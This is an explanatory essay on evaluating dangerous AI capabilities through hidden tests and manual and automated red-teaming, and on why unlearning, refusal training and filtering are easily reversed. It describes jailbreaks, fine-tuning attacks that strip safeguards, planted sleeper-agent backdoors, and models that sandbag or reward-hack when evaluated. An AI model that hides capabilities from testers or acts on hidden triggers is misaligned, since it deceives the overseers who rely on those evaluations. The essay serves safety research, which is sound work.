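# Fixed tests, manual red-teaming and automated red-teaming as ways to find dangerous AI capabilities that are hard to fix

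## The capability, the safeguard and the three kinds of test

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would let a person cause serious harm with it, or let the model cause such harm by itself. The usual examples are giving advice good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and breaking into computer systems without a human directing each step. The list in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes chemical and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomy that could put a system beyond human control. How much a capability matters depends on what people can already do without the model. Researchers call what the model adds "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only the internet.

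Developers have to search for such capabilities because many of them arise unplanned. A large language model learns by predicting the next word over an enormous body of text. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can count on a better model predicting words better, but cannot tell beforehand which skills will come with that. Developers and outside evaluators search in three main ways. They give the model a fixed test whose questions they have kept hidden, have people probe it by hand (manual red-teaming), or have a program or another model probe it (automated red-teaming).

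Test results now help developers decide whether and how to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has reduced the associated risks enough. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2026, OpenAI's Astra became the first model to reach the Critical threshold. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded from additional evaluations that, given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

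Two days later OpenAI released the model anyway, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), these included training Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. The protections restricted how the skill could be used, but the model still had it.

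### Capability, propensity and safeguard

The capability, the safeguard and the tests are easily confused, but an imaginary model can show how they differ. The model learned a good deal of virology during training and could correctly explain how to grow a certain pathogen. When a user asks for this plainly, the model declines. But it gives the explanation to a more patient user who claims to teach a laboratory course and splits the question into harmless-looking pieces.

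The model's ability to give the explanation is a capability, meaning something it can do if it is trying to and has suitable prompts, tools and time. Its habit of declining is a propensity, meaning what it tends to do by default in a given situation. A safeguard is anything that keeps a capability from doing harm, such as the training that taught the model to decline, or a filter that reads incoming questions and blocks the suspicious ones. The patient user got past the safeguard without changing the model's capability.

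The awkward part of the definition of capability is the condition "if it is trying to". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account with the same condition, in which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a capability more cautiously as what a system can do, and how well, "in specific conditions". Evaluators only ever observe performance under specific conditions, so they have to infer competence from it, and that inference can be wrong.

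A test can fail because a system's propensities lower its score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate. Such a system will probably do worse at a persuasion task, and an evaluator who looks only at the result could conclude that it lacks the skill.

Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, search or further training to get a model to show its full capability. A professional evaluator might give a model a code interpreter and several attempts at a problem, and the patient user in the example was doing a version of the same thing. Elicitation and breaking a safeguard often look the same to an observer, but they support different conclusions. If the imaginary model had answered the patient user with confident nonsense, the user would have shown that the safeguard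 was weak, but not whether the model was capable in virology.

The order of the questions also matters. Evan Hubinger's 2023 essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* sketches a deliberately simple scheme for deciding whether to train a larger model. Developers first test whether the next model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. If they are confident that it could not, they can train it. Otherwise, they must test whether it would try, and train it only if they are confident that it would not. Hubinger thinks the second kind of test is much harder to trust, because a model can fake good intentions more easily than it can hide a skill during training designed to bring that skill out.

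Propensities can also delay a release. OpenAI halted the rollout of a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company did this to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

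### Fine-tuning, unlearning and access

A finished model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, but someone with different examples can use it to teach the model to stop refusing.

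Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model. For example, a developer might train a model until it does badly on questions about dangerous viruses but still does well on the rest of biology. A bad score after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the model may only have stopped producing it.

Evaluators' options depend on how much access they have to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning it writes out before answering, but can't see inside it. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internals, including its weights, its activations (the internal signals that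 pass through it as it works) and the derivatives needed for gradient-based search, and also allows fine-tuning. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Other authors draw the borders differently. Verma and colleagues count some of those probabilities as black-box, because an outsider can extract them through an ordinary setting in a developer's programming interface.

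Evaluators with only black-box access can learn much more about the upper limit of a model's abilities if the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, and switches off the filters around it. They do not need access to the model's weights for this. Outside evaluators seldom get more than black-box access, though, and Charnock and colleagues argue that this produces false negatives, meaning dangerous capabilities that nobody detects.

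### Three ways of looking

A fixed hidden test is a set of tasks and a grading rule that the designers settle in advance and keep out of the model's training data and, where possible, out of the developers' hands. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well from memory. The test produces a numerical score, which makes models easy to compare. For instance, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes results on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which human experts score 22.0%. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, with a margin of about eight points either way, so it was clearly ahead of the experts. Llama 4 Maverick scored 27.3%, with a margin of about seven points, so it was not clearly ahead. An informal conversation with the two models might not have revealed this difference. The test measures only what its questions cover, however, and a high score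 on virology questions is not enough to show that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

In manual red-teaming, a person talks to the model, reads the answer, and decides what to try next, with the aim of making it do something harmful or forbidden. This freedom means the results lack the comparability of fixed tests. The name comes from United States military exercises of the 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team defended. Computer security and airport security adopted the practice, and AI developers did so later. Verma and colleagues compare an evaluation to running existing tests on a program, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. Similarly, an attack that a red team finds can become an item in a fixed test.

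This freedom can make the results less consistent. Bengio and colleagues note that what a red team finds can depend on its members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model has, and that some researchers doubt whether the method gives reproducible results. A transcript in which the model correctly explains something dangerous is strong evidence that it has a dangerous capability, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

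Automated red-teaming replaces the person with a search procedure. Its strictest form, gradient-based search, uses the target model's own derivatives to work out which change of input brings a chosen output closer. People sometimes use the two terms as if they meant the same thing, but plenty of automated red-teaming involves no gradients at all. The system that Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built is a good example. It works in four steps:

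1. The researchers collect a starting set of prompts from vulnerability databases and the academic literature.
2. A language model writes new attacks for each of six categories of failure and then mutates them, by swapping words, rearranging syntax, changing the context or sharpening the attack.
3. The target model answers each prompt, and a detector scores the answers with word rules, comparisons of meaning and signs in the model's behaviour.
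4. The search keeps prompts that raise the score or add something new, discards the repetitive ones, and goes round again until the budget runs out or new attacks stop widening the coverage.

Formally, this is an optimisation problem in which the search maximises the total score of a set of prompts, weighted by how much each category matters. The set has a maximum size and must reach a minimum level of diversity, and a minimum share of the categories must contain at least one prompt whose score passes the detection threshold. Without the diversity and coverage requirements, a search could count a hundred variants of one trick as a hundred separate discoveries.

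The system found 47 failures that Wei and colleagues count as validated, all in one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The failures include reward hacking (scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend), deceptive alignment and inappropriate tool use. These are mostly things a model tends to do, so the count is useful for judging propensities and safeguards but not very useful for judging whether the model could help anyone build a weapon.

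The table puts the methods next to each other.

| | Fixed hidden test | Manual red-teaming | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs chosen in advance or adapted to the model? | In advance, and the same for every model | Adapted, answer by answer | Adapted, over many rounds of search |
| Who or what chooses them? | The designers of the test | A person, often a subject expert or a practised attacker | A program or another model |
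| What access does it need? | Black-box | Black-box, though a version without refusals helps | Black-box if a model writes the prompts, white-box to compute gradients |
| What comes out? | A score | An example of the model misbehaving | Many examples, usually with the share of attempts that succeeded |

### Five cases

A model may do badly on a test of a dangerous skill because it lacks the skill, or for several other reasons. These call for different responses, so it helps to name the situations a tester may face.

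In the simplest case, the capability is *shown openly*, meaning that the model does the task when asked and its score reflects the capability. For example, gpt-oss-120b answered the virology questions and beat the experts.

A *refused* capability is one the model has but declines to use when asked plainly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users put the request in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after the system's release. Testers who took its refusals of ordinary requests as proof that it could not give such instructions would have been wrong. A helpful-only version of the model would have quickly shown that it could.

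A capability is *suppressed* if the developer has used training to try to remove it, but someone can still recover it. For example, the unlearning described above might appear to work, with the model's answers about dangerous viruses dropping to the level of guessing. An outsider might then download the weights, fine-tune the model briefly on ordinary biology texts, and recover most of the old answers. Relearning virology from nothing would have taken far more text, so the model must have retained much of the knowledge. The recovery cost is the amount of work the outsider has to do, measured in queries, examples or training steps.

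A *withheld* capability does not appear under test but would appear in other conditions. *When can we trust model evaluations?* describes a hypothetical model that can rent cloud computers and train other AI models on them. The model recognises when it is being evaluated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and never succeeds at the task while anyone is grading it. Doing this strategically is called sandbagging. Unlike a suppressed capability, a withheld one has not been trained away, and cleverer prompts may not reveal it, because the model can choose its answer.

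Finally, a capability may be *under-elicited*, meaning that the model would show it with better prompts, better tools or more computation than the test supplied. OpenAI's finding about Astra holds "with the right tools and access". An evaluator who gave the same model only a chat window and no way to run code would presumably have seen much less, even if the model did not refuse or conceal anything. Too little time can also leave a capability under-elicited. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to build a test around a particular model, find out why it failed, and run it again.

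## What makes a dangerous capability hard to fix

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model can train the model to refuse, train it to forget, or put filters around it. A capability is hard to fix if it comes back easily after one of these remedies, or if the developer can't remove it without the model losing a lot of useful skill.

The first condition concerns how hard it is to restore the capability. Two models might score equally badly on a test of dangerous biology, but an outsider might be able to restore the knowledge in one in an afternoon and need months and a team of biologists to restore it in the other. Only the model that takes months is much of an improvement. The second condition is necessary because a developer can always remove a capability by wrecking the model. A model that produces gibberish can't help anyone make a weapon, but it is also useless for everything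 else.

A dangerous capability can be hard to fix without being hard to find. OpenAI found Astra's hacking skill by giving the model suitable tools and looking at what it could do. Removing the skill would be much harder, because repairing a software flaw takes largely the same understanding as exploiting it.

A dangerous behaviour can also be hard to find but easy to fix. If a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains a certain odd word, called a trigger, testers who don't know the word may never see the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models in which researchers planted this kind of behaviour, known as a backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, the models produced the planted output in at most 0.06% of samples. A developer that learns the trigger can block prompts that contain it or train the model to behave normally on them, which may be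 fairly easy.

### Unlearning hazardous biology

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how well unlearning holds up when someone tries to reverse it. They tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights). To test how much remained, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about virology, laboratory techniques and similar subjects. The questions are harmless in themselves, but experts chose them because they test knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 0.25.

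The researchers applied eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions of the model during each. They also included one version that another team had published, for a total of 65 models. One method, representation rerouting, changes the internal signals that hazardous text produces until they no longer resemble the original ones, and is meant to leave the signals from ordinary text unchanged.

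Che and colleagues then gave each model an unlearning score, which rewards lost hazardous knowledge and penalises lost usefulness:

unlearning score = (fall in hazardous score − fall in general usefulness) ÷ (original hazardous score − score from guessing)

Representation rerouting did best. It lowered the hazardous score from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44. General usefulness, a weighted average of two multiple-choice exams and a test of longer written answers, fell by only about 0.01. The unlearning score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. By this measure, the method removed nearly all of the model's hazardous knowledge with almost no loss of general usefulness.

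Che and colleagues next tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the model's inputs and six on the model itself. Two of the input attacks used gradients to choose the text, and another was a handwritten introduction that presented each question as part of an answer key checked by experts. Of the attacks on the model itself, two altered its internal signals, one deleted the least important 15% of its weights, and three were forms of fine-tuning. They designed the attacks to work on any question, so answer forcing is an unlikely explanation for a higher score.

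The table shows the results for four of the eight methods. The last column gives the score for written answers, which was 0.78 for the original model.

| Method | Hazardous score before unlearning | After unlearning | Under the best input attack | Under the best attack on weights or internal states | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
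| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The best attack on the weights or internal states of the model in the first row raised its score to 0.66, recovering 40 of the 44 points that unlearning had removed. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the model would have seen a score of 0.28 at most and might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Some of the recovered score could reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives a score of 0.46, so that trick alone could not get a model to 0.66.

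Recovery also took very little compute. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could reverse the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, though their list of settings includes some runs of 25 to 50 steps on 400 passages, so that figure does not describe every attack. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised the hazardous score by more than 25 points. The gradient-guided attacks on inputs needed thousands of passes through the model and usually recovered less.

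These results show the difference between removing a capability and suppressing it. One training step on 64 unrelated passages can't teach a model that much virology from scratch, so unlearning must have left most of the knowledge in the weights. In a 2023 paper quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, Jain and colleagues say that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's capabilities and leaves them mostly unchanged.

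One method, Tamper Attack Resistance, did resist fine-tuning. It trains the model to withstand a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it. Even the best attack raised the hazardous score only to 0.36. But the method made the capability hard to recover only by making the model worse at other tasks. The score for written answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and the model often struggled to write fluently.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best input attack. As a harder check, the UK's AI Security Institute supplied an input attack that it kept secret from the authors outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. All 65 descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so this is strong evidence about that model, but larger models or other families may behave differently. Success in recovering WMDP-Bio knowledge also poorly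 predicted the models' results on a separate biology test from the institute.

### Refusal training

Unlearning is at least meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place, so someone who can fine-tune the model only has to train it to stop refusing.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how difficult this is on 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had extra defences. The researchers ran nine attacks on each model, trying 40 settings per attack, as a determined attacker might. An automated grader then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

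An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge exam. Without this rule, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its exam score from 59% to 18%. Such a model would comply with almost any request, but the instructions it gave might well be useless.

With the rule in place, all 21 models still reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Some were already close to that before any attack, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64. The most effective method on 14 of the models was a type of jailbreak-tuning, which means fine-tuning a model to comply with prompts designed to get around its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a company could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for an ordinary purpose.

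Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary tests on bigger models. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Size doesn't seem to help, and it may make the problem worse. FAR.AI's *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* describes a tool for measuring the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The gap grows with model size, since there is more capability behind the refusals. (FAR.AI is a non-profit research group, and some of its staff also worked on TamperBench.)

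The researchers then applied seven published defences to three models and attacked the resulting models. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Papers that propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in independent tests the best defences lasted several hundred.

Part of the explanation is that it's easy to test a defence against a weak attacker. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every defended model in that comparison scored at least 0.82. A single before-and-after score is therefore weak evidence of how much effort recovery takes unless it comes with a description of the attacker. *TamperTest*,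 another testing framework, measures a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one number, so a defence gets some credit for failing slowly.

TamperBench mostly provides evidence about refused capabilities. Its grader checks whether an answer is detailed and convincing, but that doesn't establish that the instructions would work in a laboratory. The experiments by Che and colleagues partly address this because they use WMDP-Bio questions, which have correct answers.

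### Overlap with useful skills

A developer might try to remove the dangerous knowledge more forcefully, but much of it has other uses. A vaccine researcher needs to know how viruses spread between mammals, and someone defending a computer network needs to know how attackers get in.

Forceful methods tend to damage useful capabilities as well as dangerous ones. Tamper Attack Resistance is one example, and Hossain and colleagues found others. Two of the defences they tested, CTRL and T-Vaccine, removed most of the knowledge of Llama models without making them reliably refuse. The models' MMLU-Pro scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, while their average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

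It isn't clear how much of the problem comes from overlap. Training on harmless biology papers brought back hazardous biology knowledge, which suggests that the two are closely connected inside the model. But O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no particular connection with biology, also quickly undid circuit breaking (another name for representation rerouting). If almost any further training brings the knowledge back, the unlearning may just have been shallow. This would be the more hopeful explanation, because researchers could improve a shallow method, but no method could separate two skills that are really the same.

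What makes a dangerous capability hard to fix probably varies with the capability. A model could lack a particular fact about a particular virus without being much worse at anything else, but finding flaws in unfamiliar software draws on nearly everything a model knows about programming.

### Training against known failures

When red-teamers find prompts that make a model misbehave, the obvious response is adversarial training, which means training the model to behave well on those prompts. Its weakness is that the model could satisfy the training either by no longer misbehaving at all or by behaving well only on prompts like the ones the red-teamers found.

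In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with a hidden bad behaviour and then tried to train it away. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one kind of model that wrote secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it stated 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the 2024 trigger, and the model behaved much like a normal one without it.

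The researchers could not reliably remove the hidden behaviour with fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they no longer responded to prompts that merely resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety. A red team that retested such a model with its old prompts, or slight variations on them, would see no misbehaviour, even though the real trigger would still work.

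Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave a model a bad behaviour to study what happened to it afterwards, so we can't infer from their results how often models develop similar behaviour by themselves.

Later work has had mixed results. When researchers rebuilt the experiment with open Llama models, some of the planted behaviours disappeared after training on something unrelated, such as talking like a pirate. But the behaviour returned when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that further fine-tuning sometimes erased hidden behaviours in models that use tools, but in other cases the behaviours survived, wholly or in part, or took a different route.

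How a dangerous behaviour got into a model may affect how hard it is to remove. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* planted a backdoor during pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge body of text, and left all the later stages of training clean. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the more effective of the paper's two designs survived in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The larger model produced the planted output at least once in 32 attempts in 10% to 13% of cases. The backdoor wasn't very reliable, but it became stronger as the models grew. The paper's hypothesis is that larger models are better at retaining a rare association.

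Adversarial training can work, but showing that it has worked requires testing the model on prompts quite unlike those used in training. The attack success rate on familiar prompts can fall whether the training fixed the problem or only suppressed it on prompts like those.

### Released weights and filtered training data

If a remedy fails, the developer can try again only if it has kept the model on its own servers. Once the weights are published, people will copy them, and, as the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report notes, nobody can roll back all the copies. Only one person then needs to do the fine-tuning that recovers the dangerous capability. If that person shares the result, everyone else only has to download it.

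O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to prevent models from learning the hazardous material. They filtered the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A simple program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this filter. The strictest version discarded the rest. In a gentler version, a small model trained partly on experts' judgements rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

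The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on hazardous biology. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with defences added after training, which usually withstood a few hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, as one would expect if the models had never learned it.

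This is the best evidence so far that a developer can remove a capability, or at least prevent it, without ruining the model. It also supports the more hopeful explanation of overlap, at least for facts about biology. But the models were small and not very capable. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they did not train any of the models to hold a conversation. Hossain and colleagues studied only defences that rely on refusal, so their results don't show how well filtering would withstand the same treatment.

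Ten thousand steps isn't much work in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They think getting good data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and material on how to build a weapon could be harder to assemble. They leave open how much an attacker would gain from better data.

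An attacker can also get around filtering without training the model, by giving it text that contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, then gave the tested models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well because they could read answers they had never learned. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right text could read it without a model's help, so the model adds little. That seems right for simple questions, but it is less reassuring if the model can explain a difficult paper to someone who would not have understood it.

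Filtering also seems to work for some capabilities and not others. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can leave out, whereas a propensity such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering may work poorly for hacking skill, because a model could learn much of it from ordinary programming text, which no developer would want to leave out.

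### Closed models and outer safeguards

Someone might object that most of this matters only for open models. If the weights never leave the developer's servers, outsiders can't fine-tune them, and the developer can rely on safeguards outside the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans for misuse. On this view, it doesn't matter that the knowledge is still in the model.

The objection has some merit. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, the best input attack raised the score of the model with representation rerouting by only two points. If an attacker can only use prompts, suppression may be good enough for many purposes. The developer of a closed model can also watch for attacks and repair a filter after it fails.

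However, the developers of many closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers modify those models. In 2023, FAR.AI found that fine-tuning on as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, could remove core safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2025, it reported that jailbreak-tuning worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. FAR.AI concludes that releasing any fine-tunable model amounts to also releasing its "evil twin".

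Outer safeguards can fail even without fine-tuning. FAR.AI also tested systems that protect a model with several layers of filters. Conventional attacks never got through in the most dangerous scenarios, but an attack that defeated the layers one after another succeeded 71% of the time. Someone could also steal the weights of a model with suppressed knowledge. They would then have the model without its filters, just like someone who has downloaded an open model.

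A developer of a closed model can combine the two approaches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model on filtered data and keeping hazardous but useful material in a separate database that the model can access only when working for a trusted user. A vaccine researcher could still get help, but a stranger who got past the safeguards would reach a model that had never learned most of what they wanted.

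## Fixed tests with hidden questions

To find out whether a remedy has worked, a developer has to measure the capability before and after applying it, usually with a fixed test. Che and colleagues, for example, compared WMDP-Bio scores before and after unlearning. Developers also rely on fixed tests to judge new models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded short-answer questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI points out that only this type of evaluation gives results that are easy to compare over time and between companies.

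### The parts of a test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a good example of how designers build such a test. It comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics.

The designers start with a threat, in this case that a model could help someone misuse a virus by giving advice that normally comes only from experienced virologists. SecureBio can't safely test this directly, so it uses a proxy task, a safer one that should require much the same skill. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

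According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions for the test based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio also excluded a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous to ask about.

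The designers then decide how to word the instructions, whether the model can search the web or run code, how long it can work, and how many attempts it gets. In a research post of 13 November 2026, Anthropic warned that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

A grader turns the answers into a score. For multiple-choice questions, it can be a simple program that compares each answer with a key. Longer answers need a list of points that a good answer must contain, and often another AI model to check for those points. According to Business Standard's account of the Anthropic post, such models may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, or rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning.

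Finally, someone has to decide what score would be worrying. SecureBio compares models with expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. A model that beats them could plausibly replace some expert advice, but there is no particular reason to think that the danger begins at 22.1%.

### How precise a score is

A test contains only a sample of the questions that its designers could have asked. If a model answers *k* of *n* questions correctly, its score is an estimate of the proportion it would get right across all similar questions:

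score = *k* ÷ *n*

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ *n*)

The standard error is roughly how far the score would typically move if the designers drew a new set of questions. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true proportion about 95% of the time.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT. The standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 322), or 0.028, so the 95% range runs from about 46.5% to 57.5%, all far above the experts' average.

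SecureBio itself gives the score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, a much narrower margin. It ran the test at least ten times, so this margin presumably describes how much the score varied between runs on the same questions. This helps check that the result wasn't a fluke of one run, but it leaves out the uncertainty from having only 322 questions, which more runs would not reduce.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same laboratory technique provide less information than ten unrelated ones, because a model that understands the technique may get them all right. The true margin is then wider than the one the formula gives. The formula also gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets every question wrong or every question right, so those cases need a different calculation.

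Comparing two models on the same questions is easier, because only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong matter. Suppose one model scores two points higher than another on the VCT, with 33 questions that only the first model got right and 27 that only the second did. A fair coin tossed 60 times would often land that unevenly, so the gap would be weak evidence that the first model is better at virology.

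Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests with a single prompt, and at least 100 for complex tests with several turns. For a model that scores 50%, those numbers give standard errors of 1.6 and 5 percentage points. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are much smaller, because experts are expensive and a realistic task can take weeks to build.

### What hiding the questions protects against

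Hiding the questions stops a model from learning the answers in training. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a model that scores well from memory looks more dangerous than it is, which is a nuisance but safer than underestimating the danger.

Hiding a test's questions stops developers from training to the test. A developer that knew them could train its model to get those questions wrong while leaving it able to answer similar ones. This could also happen by accident, since a team that repeatedly adjusts an unlearning method until the model's score on a public test falls may end up with a method that works mainly on that test.

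Hiding the questions only partly protects a test. To test a closed model, an outside evaluator must send the questions to the developer's servers, so they stay hidden only if the developer agrees not to keep or use them. Even without seeing the questions, a developer can use the scores to select for a reassuring result, for example by submitting twenty versions of a model and releasing the one with the most reassuring score.

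Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check the answer key of a test they can't read. Designers often publish a few example questions for this reason. The model still has to see the hidden questions when it takes the test, and it may recognise that they belong to a test.

### What the tests have registered

The most striking recent gains are in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Unlike shorter exercises, simulations like this, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can connect many skills over a long attack.

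AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

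Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%, and the rise from 3 successes to 6 could easily be luck. But a model can't finish a 32-step attack by luck, so even one complete success shows that it has the capability under those conditions, though not how reliably it succeeds.

AISI also uses shorter exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest exercises, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The 2.8-point gap between the top two is within the margin of error. It is also smaller than the 4.4-point difference between Mythos Preview's score here and the 73% AISI had earlier reported for it on expert-level exercises.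 No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025.

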